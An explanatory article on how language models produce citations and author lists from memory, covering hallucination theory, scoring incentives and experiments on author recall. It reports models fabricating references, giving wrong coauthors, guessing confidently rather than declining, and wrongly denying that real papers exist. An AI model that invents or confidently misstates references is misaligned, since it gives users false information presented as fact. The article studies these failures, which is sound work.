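# How language models answer questions about citations and authors without access to documents

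## What is being asked, and the kinds of reply

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece, after learning from a large collection of web pages, books and articles. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on these models. People ask them who wrote a paper, what its full reference is, or which paper supports a claim. Sometimes the chatbot can search the web first, but often it has no search tool and no copy of the paper, so it can use only what it learned in training. It may answer correctly, cite a paper that nobody wrote, suggest trying Google Scholar, or occasionally state outright that a real paper does not exist.

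Answering without any outside material is usually called "closed-book" question answering, a term that comes from school exams. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) used it for a test in which the model gets only the question. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2022) makes the comparison with an open-book exam, in which the student may search outside texts. The equivalent for a model is retrieval, which means fetching documents or database records and placing them in the model's input before it answers.

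### Where a closed-book answer comes from

A model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, and large models have many billions of them. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next small piece of a text, and after each attempt a procedure adjusts the weights to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, using examples of good replies and ratings of the model's own replies, so that the model follows instructions and behaves like an assistant instead of only continuing text. The information stored in the weights is called the model's parametric memory.

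Whether this memory comes from the training text can be checked by removing facts from that text. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares models trained on ordinary text with models trained on an anonymised version. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, the closed-book accuracy of a model with 1.7 billion weights was 34.7% when trained on the ordinary text and 3.9% when trained on the anonymised version.

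Models probably learn facts about a paper mainly from the reference lists of later papers. Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, point out that a paper's own title page appears rarely in training data, whereas every later paper that cites it repeats its authors, title and year. A famous paper's entry therefore appears thousands of times and an obscure one's perhaps twice. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, also start from the idea that learning to predict the next piece of text reinforces frequent facts and leaves rare ones open to error. Part of this is inference, because nobody outside the companies can inspect the commercial models' training data. But when Zhong and colleagues searched two open collections of training text, highly cited papers did appear more often.

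Producing a reference from this memory takes a few steps, which repeat:

1. Software cuts the user's question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words.
2. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one.
3. The software picks one, usually from among the most probable, and adds it to the text.
4. The model runs the computation again with the longer text.

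A model writes a reference from left to right, sometimes half a surname at a time. Suppose the text so far contains the title "Attention Is All You Need", a 2017 paper that nearly everyone in the field has cited, and its first author, Ashish Vaswani. The second author, Noam Shazeer, might then get a probability of 95% (the percentages here are invented). For a paper that three people have cited, the most likely second author might get 4%, with the rest spread across hundreds of other plausible surnames. The model still writes a surname and then treats it like any other part of the text, so the rest of the reference tends to fit it. The punctuation and layout look equally good in both cases because the training data contained millions of references, even if it didn't contain this one.

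If this picture is right, invented details should vary between attempts and remembered ones should stay the same. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier study with roughly that result. Models gave inconsistent author lists for references they had made up, but accurately recalled who wrote the real ones.

A library catalogue looks up the title and copies out the stored record, or returns nothing if it has no record. A language model has no equivalent empty result. It produces "I don't know" only if training has made those tokens probable enough for that question. Post-training could make this reply more likely, though *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that human ratings can also make it less likely, by penalising "I don't know" and rewarding confident replies.

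Parametric memory also ends at a training cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. This date is not exact. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, note that the company also reports a broader cutoff of January 2026, and that the model's knowledge is most reliable up to the earlier date. A model's memory probably contains almost nothing about a paper published shortly before the cutoff, since hardly anyone had time to cite it. A model also has no clock. In two small open models, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found that the year the model gives as current comes from post-training (*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*).

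### Why the same model behaves differently in a chatbot

Developers' programs send text to a model and receive text back through an application programming interface (API). The model receives only what the program sends, unless the developer switches on extra tools. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) questioned models through an API without web search, so they measured closed-book behaviour.

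In a chatbot, the model receives more than the user's messages. The company puts instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation, and the chatbot may also run a search and add the results to the model's input. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the instructions in the Claude apps do not apply to the API, and chats with web search turned on use versions that the company does not publish. One published version, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), inserts the current date and gives the end of May 2026 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge. The same model receives neither when used through the API with no system prompt. So if a user gets a sound reference in the app and a researcher gets a made-up one through the API, both may be describing the model correctly.

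Search helps because it turns recall into something closer to copying. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that accuracy rose sharply for every model it tested when the input included a passage containing the answer. But a model with a search tool does not necessarily answer from the search results. When Rao and Callison-Burch turned on web search for three leading models, accuracy was still 27.7 percentage points lower on recent papers than on popular ones. They take this as a sign that the models still rely on parametric memory, although they also attribute the especially poor results on 2026 papers to search indexes that had not caught up.

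### Three different tasks

"Asking a model about citations" covers at least three jobs, and a result from one of them does not carry over to the others.

The narrowest question is who wrote a given paper. Zhong and colleagues ask it by supplying the paper's title and year. The question has one right answer, which anyone can check in a good database. The papers in their test have 3.7 authors on average, so a reply can be partly right. Zhong and colleagues therefore count matched, invented and missed authors separately.

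Supplying a reference for a claim is a looser task than naming a paper's authors, because several papers may support the same claim and the model can choose a famous one. Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to fill the gap with a title, authors, journal, year and identifier. The model has to choose a paper before it can describe one, so it may invent the paper itself, which cannot happen when the user has named a real one. Topaz and colleagues checked whether each paper existed and whether its details were right, but not whether it supported the passage, so a reference could pass their test and still be useless to a reader.

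Users may also ask a model to list a researcher's papers or coauthors. Kalhor and Mashhadi gave each model a researcher's name and field and asked for the top coauthors. Answers to this kind of request are the hardest of the three to grade because the databases differ so much. For the researchers in their sample, Google Scholar lists about 15 coauthors each and the open database OpenAlex about 172, with very little overlap between the two lists. A name that looks invented when checked against one database may belong to a real coauthor listed in the other.

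### One question, seven replies

The people, paper and journal in this example are invented. In 2026 Kersti Tamm, Joseph Okello and Piet Verbruggen publish "Low-Cost Gauges for Peatland Water Tables" in the small journal *Bog Hydrology Letters*. Nobody has cited it yet. A user of a model without search asks for the full reference to Tamm's 2026 paper on cheap water gauges for peat bogs.

| Content of the reply | Kind of reply | Error? |
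|---|---|---|
| The true title, journal and year, with Tamm, Okello and Verbruggen as authors | Correct answer | No |
| Tamm and Saar, "Affordable Sensing of Mire Hydrology", *Wetland Methods*, 2026, which no one wrote | Fabricated reference | Yes |
| The true title, journal and year, with Tamm, Saar and Kask as authors | Metadata error | Yes |
| "I can't give reliable details for this paper." | Declining | No |
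| "Could you paste the first page?" | Request for the document | No |
| "Try Google Scholar, or ask a librarian." | Referral | No |
| "Tamm has published no such paper, and 2026 has not happened yet." | Denial | Yes |

The fabricated reference, the wrong coauthors and the denial are errors because each gives the user false information. The wrong coauthors may well be the hardest to catch, because a search for the real title finds the paper and a busy reader will often not check the names. A search for the fabricated title finds nothing, which warns the reader that something is wrong.

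The denial goes wrong in its reasoning as well. A model without retrieval cannot tell a paper that does not exist from a paper that its training data left out, so the absence of a memory supports "I have no record of this" and nothing stronger. Anthropic's published instructions for Claude Opus 5 take this line. They tell the model to neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it cannot verify, and to point the user to web search. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a related change in August 2026, when the company clarified how its assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. (If the user had asked for a paper that really was imaginary, the first half of the denial would have been true, though only by luck.)

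Declining, asking for the document and referring the user elsewhere are all reasonable replies when a model lacks the information. Topaz and colleagues call it appropriate for a model to abstain when it cannot ground a citation. Asking for the document is less useful than a referral, which tells the user where to look, because a user who could paste the first page would seldom need to ask who wrote the paper. These replies are reasonable only if the model really lacks the information, so refusing to say who wrote "Attention Is All You Need" would be a failure to help.

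Some replies don't fit neatly into the table. For example, some decline and then add placeholder names, which the model invents and labels as hypothetical or as an example of the format. These names could mislead someone who copies them without the label, but not someone who reads the whole reply.

Researchers also classify these errors differently. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a citation as a hallucination, the common word for plausible but false output, if no authoritative source matches all of its essential details. The reply with Saar and Kask is a hallucination by that definition. Topaz and colleagues would count the same reply as a "verifiable" reference if it also had a working identifier, and would record the wrong authors separately. The choice of definition matters because so many bad references are distortions of real ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) classed only 6%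 of the hallucinated citations in its audit as outright fabrications. Using "fabricated reference" only for works that cannot be found, and "metadata error" for real works with wrong details, avoids most of the confusion.

### What a "hallucination rate" divides by

Even once the categories are settled, the fabrication rate depends on whether we divide by questions asked or questions answered. In a hypothetical example, two models each get 100 questions. Model A answers all 100 and fabricates 30 references. Model B declines 60 questions, answers 40 and fabricates 12 references.

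| | Declined | Answered | Fabricated | Share of all questions | Share of answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% |
| Model B | 60 | 40 | 12 | 12% | 30% |

Two models can fabricate references at the same rate among the questions they answer but at very different rates among all the questions they are asked. If a model gets N questions, declines D of them and fabricates F references, its rate is F/N for all questions and F/(N − D) for answered questions. The first rate equals the second multiplied by the share of questions the model answers, so a model can lower the first by declining more often, without improving the references it gives. For example, a model that declined 99 of 100 questions and fabricated a reference for the last one would have a rate of 1% for all questions and 100% for answered questions.

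The first rate measures how often someone who asks a question will get a fake reference, while anyone who already has a reference from the model needs the second. Topaz and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated 10.2% of all its responses but 21.3% of those in which it answered.

In a forced answer test, the instructions don't allow the model to decline, so D should be close to zero and the two rates nearly equal. Zhong and colleagues tell the model to return only author names, which has much the same effect. Other studies discard refusals. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) discards every "Unknown", which makes sense because it studies conflicts between what a model recalls and other information, and there can be no such conflict when the model recalls nothing. Kalhor and Mashhadi filter out both refusals and coauthor lists with no support in the databases, so their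 scores cannot show how often a model declined or made up a whole list.

Dropping the declined questions can also make a comparison unfair, because models may not decline at random. Suppose model B declined mostly on obscure papers. Its 40 answers would then be about better-known papers, and model A might have fabricated only 4 references on those same questions. Model A's rate there would be 10% and model B's would be 30%, although the table gives both 30%.

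## Theory: why a model guesses a reference when it could decline

Chatbots sometimes fabricate references when they lack the answer, even though they could decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a prominent explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They argue that pre-training leads a model to produce some false statements even if its training text contains none, and that most of the tests developers use afterwards give more points for guessing than for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument and added an experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in the journal *Nature*.

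The 2025 paper starts with an example from that May, when the team asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the chatbots searched the web.

| | Title | University and year |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
| DeepSeek R1 | "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" | Harvard, 2005 |
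| Llama 4 Scout | "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" | MIT, 2007 |
| The real dissertation | "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" | Carnegie Mellon, 2001 |

All three titles are wrong, but two of them contain "Machine Learning", as the real one does, and ChatGPT named the right university and was off by only one year. The models seem to have learned what Kalai works on and what dissertation titles sound like, but they lacked the exact title, which can't be inferred from such patterns.

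Three answers illustrate the problem but are too few to show how common it is. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's own summary of the paper, also describes the test differently, saying that a single chatbot gave three different wrong titles. In another test, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, so permission to decline did not stop it from guessing.

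### Recognising a valid statement and writing one

The argument about pre-training compares two tasks. One is to write a valid statement. The other is to sort a pile of statements, half of them true and half plausible but false. Any language model can do the sorting, because it assigns a probability to every piece of text: we choose a cutoff and call a statement valid if its probability is higher. Kalai and colleagues set the cutoff at 1 divided by the number of plausible false statements, and prove that

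error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. The theorem needs only a weak version of this. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the cutoff and their share of the training text. Pre-training should keep δ small, because a model that gave this group too much or too little probability could predict its training text better by rescaling its probabilities.

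An invented example shows where the 2 comes from. Suppose there are 10 true references and 1,000 plausible false ones, so the cutoff is 0.1%. The model hasn't learned some of the true references and gives each of those a probability below 0.1%, although together they make up 30% of the references in its training text. If the model is calibrated, 30% of the references it writes must also come from below the cutoff. True references below the cutoff can make up at most 1% (10 × 0.1%) of all the references it writes, so at least 29% are false. In the sorting task, only half the pile is true statements, so the unlearned references make up 15% of it, and the model sorts all of those wrongly. The formula gives the same minimum, 2 × 15% − 1% = 29%.

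False references above the cutoff have a similar effect. Each one makes up 1/2,000 of the pile, but the model writes it more than once in every 1,000 attempts.

So if the model can't tell real references from plausible fakes, a good imitation of its training text will include fakes. This doesn't make false statements inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be very bad at predicting text. Post-training can also make a model less calibrated, as OpenAI found when it tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The theorem therefore describes a model fresh from pre-training and applies only indirectly to a chatbot.

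### Facts that appear once

An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), gives a way to estimate how many false statements to expect. It deals with arbitrary facts, its term for facts that nobody could work out from other facts. For example, no rule reveals what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday, whereas someone who knows the rules of arithmetic can check a sum they have never seen.

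A model can't learn an arbitrary fact that its training text leaves out. We can't count the missing facts, but we can estimate them from the facts that appear exactly once, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she saw only once. Then the chance that her next sighting is a new species is about 20%. By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would be new to the model. A calibrated model keeps producing birthdays at the usual rate, so it should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

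The estimate uses facts that appear once as a proxy for facts that never appear. It doesn't imply that models forget whatever they see once, and it would hold even if a model memorised every one of those birthdays.

Kalai and Vempala also explain why the model doesn't stop when it has nothing to recall. In training text, writers rarely begin to state a fact and then break off to admit they don't know it. Reference lists must be an extreme case, since scholars don't publish entries that say they forgot an author's name.

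The 2025 paper extends the result to questions, and to training text that contains some "I don't know" replies. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, N is the number of training examples, and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays E is 364. With a billion examples and s = 20%, the second term takes off 0.55 percentage points and the third about 0.5, which leaves 19% for a perfectly calibrated model. With only 10,000 examples the third term would be about 90 points and the bound would be useless. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly s, so the bound can't be much higher than it is.

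These results assume an idealised world, and some of the assumptions matter for references. In the 2023 version, each document holds at most one fact, the training text has no errors, and the world never changes. Kalai and Vempala reply that these conditions are favourable, so real models should do worse. That seems right for errors in the training text, but it is less clear for the assumption that the facts are arbitrary. The 2025 version picks each correct answer at random from all the possible ones, whereas researchers often publish with the same coauthors. A model that has learned that two hydrologists usually publish together can guess one from the other, and will often be right about a paper it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala concede that a model can likewise guess the lunch of someone who eats the same thing every day.

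*Innovation* (2026) criticizes the 2023 framework for counting a statement as true only if the source of the training documents contains it. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a correct reference to a paper that Wikipedia never mentions would count as a hallucination. The 2025 version largely avoids this problem by allowing any set of statements to be defined as errors, but it has to assume that the training text contains none of them.

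### Do rarely cited papers explain invented references?

Invented references were among the first hallucinations to attract wide notice, yet Kalai and Vempala concluded that their bound gives no reason to expect them. People publish papers to have them noticed, so a reference should appear several times in the training text. If almost no references appear exactly once, the bound is close to zero.

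Even obscure papers can appear more than once in a model's training data. If the invented peatland paper by Tamm, Okello and Verbruggen were real, it could recur there even though nobody has cited it. Kalai and Vempala note in a footnote that a paper without a single citation still often appears on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' web pages and in several publication indexes. The only exception they allow is for very recent papers, such as those from the last day.

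The full details of an obscure paper may appear in training data less often than the footnote implies. Developers filter the web pages they collect and remove duplicates, so not every page ends up in the training data. A CV may also repeat the title but shorten the author list to "Tamm et al.", leaving out names that a user might ask for.

The bound can also obscure errors on little-known papers, because it depends on the share of all mentions, and famous papers supply most of those. Suppose the training text contains 10,000 references to 1,000 papers, of which 500 appear once and 500 appear 19 times each. The papers that appear once account for only 500 of the 10,000 references, so s is 5%. The bound then predicts errors on about 5% of questions if users ask about papers in the same proportions as reference lists cite them. Someone who asks mostly about obscure papers could see far more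 errors. Kalai and colleagues accept that real questions won't match the training text in this way, and expect the mismatch to raise error rates.

Recent papers cause more trouble than a one-day exception would suggest. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, put 144 research questions to four models without retrieval and asked for five references each time. They counted a reference as existing if its details closely matched a record in Crossref or Semantic Scholar, two large databases of publications. By this test 38% of Claude Sonnet's references existed. When the prompt also required papers from a recent period, typically about five years long, the figure fell to 12%, and GPT-4o's fell from 24% to 2%. Nearly all the references still carried a year inside the period. Most papers from a five-year window have had plenty of time to reach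 CVs and indexes, so the one-day exception can't account for the drop. (The window also excludes older classics, which models probably recall best, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of age alone.)

Rarely cited papers therefore explain only why some references are missing from a model's memory altogether. They don't explain errors about a paper that appeared five or twenty times in the training data, since by the logic of the bound the model had the chance to learn it. Such errors are still possible because the bound is only a minimum, and the actual error rate can be far higher.

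Invented references must have another cause. In 2023 Kalai and Vempala suggested that the cause is limited capacity. A model may have far more weights than there are papers, but those weights must also store everything else. In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues grant that references should recur and that models have been notorious for inventing them anyway. They suggest that the network represents this kind of information poorly. A database filled from the same training text would be more reliable. This explanation is plausible, but it is much looser than the theorem and has no number to test. Experiments that compare recall of authors across papers with different citation counts are a more direct check.

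### How right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Developers could in principle teach a model to decline after pre-training, but according to the second half of the theory, the way most tests are graded gives them a reason not to. Most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of naming the right author, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best choice under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because at least one answer must have some chance of being right. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

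The remedy they propose is old, and some school exams use it. The question states a confidence level t, and tells the model to answer only if its confidence is higher. A correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model is right with probability p, a guess earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. So the penalty makes it worth answering only in the cases where the instructions ask for an answer. For the guess with a 30% chance, the scores are:

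| Confidence wanted (t) | Cost of an error | Average score for guessing | Score for declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6.0 | 0 |

(The 2025 preprint prints the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3, and so does the *Nature* version.)

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it is harder to establish that this kind of grading is why chatbots guess. OpenAI concedes in its summary that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed mechanism is that developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by their test scores, and so favour whatever raises those scores. Vempala (2025), in a talk that shares the paper's title, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, makes the stronger claim that post-training itself penalises "I don't know"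 as heavily as an error.

Both explanations are plausible. The natural test would be to train the same model under two grading schemes and compare the results, but neither paper does this. A rival explanation is that human raters prefer confident replies, which would lead a model to guess even if every public benchmark changed its scoring.

### Why author lists are fragile

Author lists make the problem worse, because a list is right only if every name is. Suppose a paper has four authors and the model has an 80% chance of recalling each one, independently of the others. The chance that all four are right is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. With eight authors it is about 17%. To get a four-author list right 80% of the time, the model would need to recall each name almost 95% of the time.

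Independence is a simplification. The names appear together in every reference to the paper, so a model that has learned one has probably learned the rest, and an early wrong surname may make later errors more likely. The whole list would be right 80% of the time if the model always got all four names right or wrong together, and only 20% of the time if its errors never fell on the same list. Since the names tend to be right or wrong together, the true figure is probably between the 41% that independence gives and 80%.

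This affects when a model should decline. At t = 0.75, the full list has a 41% chance of being right and scores 0.41 − 0.59 × 3 = −1.36 on average, so the model should not give it. The first author alone scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. The best reply is then "The first author is Tamm, but I'm not sure about the others", if the grader accepts partial answers, which many don't. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged and partial answers, and in their theorem a reply with one false name counts the same as a reply with four.

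### Do benchmarks now penalise wrong answers?

Kalai and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks from influential leaderboards, including tests of science questions, mathematics and programming. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies on a scale from 1 to 10, and Kalai and colleagues warn that "I don't know" may still score below a decent reply that contains a false statement. One exception outside this group is the net score, a recent measure that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each error.

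The scoring method can reverse a ranking. For SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, people often report only the share that a model answers correctly, although the test's creators intended otherwise. By that measure, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declines and makes far fewer errors.

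The 2026 paper also tested four leading models from late 2025 on SimpleQA. It reports the share of correct answers and the score when each error loses 1 point. Subtracting the score from the share of correct answers gives the share of wrong answers, and the models declined the rest. The last column shows the score when the question stated the scoring rule.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score if an error costs 1 | Same, with the rule stated |
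|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Claude Opus 4.5 comes last by 12 points when only correct answers count. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, it moves ahead of GPT-5 and Grok 4 because it declined a third of the questions. When the question includes the scoring rule, the other models answer more cautiously and Claude falls back to last. The authors caution that they used default settings and did not design a controlled comparison, so the small gaps between models mean little.

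Claude's results also suggest that its caution was justified. When the instructions told it to guess if unsure, its share of correct answers rose from 37% to 46%. If it answered all the questions it had previously declined, and its other answers stayed the same, it got about 9 of every 33 right, or 27%. That is close to the 30% guess in the example above, and well below the 50% that would make answering worthwhile with a penalty of 1. Claude also declined often even though popular benchmarks gave no credit for declining, which is a problem for the strong form of the theory. The incentive to guess evidently doesn't determine what every developer does.

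The experiment mainly tested whether scoring discourages a known way of reducing errors. The model answers twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and declines if they don't. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44% to 14%, but correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at correct answers would reject the change. When the scoring rule was stated in the question, the same method improved the score of all four models at every penalty tested.

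However, stating a penalty did not make the models cautious enough. They declined more as the penalty rose, but without the agreement check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by declining every question.

One likely reason is that models are sometimes confident when they are wrong. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, studied errors in which a model's confidence exceeded its average confidence in its correct answers. When they measured confidence by how often repeated answers agreed, one of several measures they used, 42% of the errors that Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, made on a trivia test were of this kind. Models invited to refuse did so less often on these questions than on the ones behind their other errors, and further training to reject wrong answers also worked less well on them. A model that recalls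 the same wrong coauthor every time would count as confident by the agreement measure, and a penalty of 3 would give it no reason to decline.

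## Experiments that force an answer: naming authors from memory

If models invent references because they have seen the real ones too rarely, their errors should fall as papers become better known. Zhong and colleagues tested this by asking three models who wrote papers with zero to several thousand citations. The instructions didn't let the models decline, so a cautious model couldn't lower its error rate by staying silent. This makes the results a fairly clean measure of memory, but a poor guide to what a chatbot would tell a user.

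### How the test works

Zhong and colleagues began with 10 million random papers from the Open Academic Graph, a database that ends in 2019. They kept English journal and conference papers that had at most 20 authors and whose title and first author matched a record in Semantic Scholar, which supplied citation counts as of September 2025. This left 1.92 million papers. The median paper had 7 citations, and 37% had two or fewer.

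A simple random sample would have included almost no famous papers. So the team sorted the papers into 13 bands by citation count, most of them twice as wide as the one before, and chose up to 100 papers per band in each of eight fields, including medicine, physics and psychology. The highest bands didn't have enough papers, so the final sample was 9,108 papers instead of 10,400.

The prompt contained a paper's title and year, six sample questions with answers, and an instruction to reply with only a comma-separated list of names. Software compared the reply with the true author list and counted a match whenever the surname and first initial agreed. This is lenient, since "W. Zhang" could be any of thousands of people.

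For each paper, M is the number of matched authors, H the number of invented ones and U the number of true authors that the model missed. The error is

(H + U) / (M + H + U)

Suppose a paper has four authors, and the model returns four names of which one is right. Then M = 1, H = 3 and U = 3, so the error is 6/7, or 0.86. With two of the four names right, the error is 4/6, or 0.67. The team also calculated a simpler figure, the share of generated names that are invented, which is 75% in the first case and 50% in the second. The error is higher than this share because it counts each wrong name twice, once as an invention and once for the true author it displaced.

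### Errors fall slowly as citations rise

For papers with 0–2 citations, the error was above 0.98 for all three models. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, it was 0.364 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 0.362 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.169 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results for the citation ranges in between are more surprising. This table uses the simpler figure, averaged over the three models.

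| Citations | Share of the 1.92 million papers | Share of generated names that are invented |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 36.9% | 98.1% |
| 17–32 | 12.9% | 94.2% |
| 129–256 | 2.9% | 85.5% |
| 513–1,024 | 0.3% | 70.2% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 0.1% | 58.0% |
| Over 4,096 | 0.01% | 23.9% |

Most of the names that models give for papers with just over 128 citations are wrong, even though fewer than 5% of papers ever pass that count. GPT-4o gave the complete author list, with nobody added or left out, for only about 3% of papers with 129–256 citations. The sample also has a far higher proportion of famous papers than the literature does, so the unweighted results overstate the models' accuracy. If we weight each citation band by its share of the 1.92 million papers, about 95% of the names are invented.

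A paper with 200 citations appears in 200 reference lists, and the training data probably includes at least a few of them. So models seem to get authors wrong even when their names appear several times in the training data, which fits the suggestion that networks store this kind of information poorly.

Better-known papers might differ from obscure ones in other ways, such as age or team size, so Zhong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that also included the number of authors, title length, year and field. Each doubling of citations still cut the odds of an error by 34–36%. Going from 2 citations to 4,096 takes eleven doublings. At 35% each, they reduce an error rate of 98% (odds of 49 to 1) to about 30% (odds of 0.43 to 1).

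GPT-4o's average error also varied by field and was higher in materials science (0.97) than in physics (0.85). Longer author lists don't explain this, because the medical papers had more authors on average than the materials science papers (5.0 against 4.2), and GPT-4o still did better on them. The team guesses that less of the materials science literature is freely available in a form that is easy to collect.

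### Do citations measure what the model has seen?

Citation count is only a proxy for how often a paper appears in a model's training data. Zhong and colleagues checked this proxy in two ways on a separate sample of 6,048 papers, and both checks gave messy results.

The first measure was the number of Google results for a paper's title and authors. One paper with no citations, "Is this tragic or comic" by H. White, returned 49.3 million results because the words are common. After the team dropped the highest fifth of the counts in each citation band, papers averaged about 3 results in every band up to 128 citations and 282 in the top band.

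As a second check, the team counted how often a title and its first author appeared together in open collections of training text. In the larger collection, the average count rose from 0.02 for papers with 0–2 citations to 661 in the top citation band. A few papers account for most of that top average, since the median in the band was only 4.5. The count also depends heavily on formatting, and the top band's average fell from 661 to 18 when the team capitalised every word of the titles.

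So citation counts are a good proxy for comparing famous papers with ordinary ones. They are a weaker proxy for comparing a paper with 5 citations to one with 50, and about 89% of the 1.92 million papers have 64 citations or fewer. The counts also include citations made after the models finished training. Noise of this kind would usually make a real relationship look weaker than it is, so it doesn't undermine the overall pattern. But we can't conclude that a model needs a particular number of citations to learn a paper's authors.

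### First authors, later authors and extra names

Models name first authors most accurately. When GPT-4o got at least one author right, it missed the first author 41.7% of the time and the tenth 70.5% of the time. It named last authors no more accurately than their position would suggest, even though the last author leads the laboratory in many fields. An obvious explanation is that shortened author lists such as "Tamm et al." give only the first author. But part of the gap may come from the choice of papers, since the tenth-author figure covers only papers with at least ten authors.

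The tenth name in a reply was also wrong more often than the first. For GPT-4o, the first name was wrong in 34.2% of these replies and the tenth in 75.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 23.6% and 56.4%. A user who has to rely on such a list can trust the first name most, but still needs to check it.

Models also add authors to papers that have only one. For single-author papers they returned 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were invented. The number of names seems to follow the typical team size in the subject, with an average of 3.1 for single-author papers in medicine and 2.1 for those in mathematics. The measure penalizes this heavily, giving an error of 0.5 when a model names the sole author correctly but adds one colleague.

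Answers about papers with eleven or more authors contained an average of 10.0 names, of which 7.0 were invented. The error is slightly lower than for single-author papers because this measure gives credit for each correct name. Long lists were harder to get right in the earlier arithmetic because it required the whole list to be correct.

The invented names are hard for a reader to spot. When Zhong and colleagues sorted surnames by likely origin, Chinese names, for example, made up 17.3% of the invented names and 16.2% of those in the dataset.

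### Recognising a team that the model can't recall

People who can't recall a name can often pick it out of a list. To test whether the same is true of a model, Zhong and colleagues showed GPT-4o the title and year of each of the 9,108 papers with four possible author lists, one of which was correct. In the basic version, the other three lists were the same length as the correct one, with names drawn at random from papers in the same field.

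Blind guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the team rescaled the results:

score = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

Guessing then scores 0 and a perfect record scores 1. GPT-4o scored 0.789 on papers with 0–2 citations, which means it chose the right list about 84% of the time, although it had recalled almost none of these authors on the open question. Across all bands, its open answer had an error above 0.5 for 8,342 papers, and it chose the right list for 93.9% of them. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the information is often stored and that the failures mostly reflect difficulty retrieving it.

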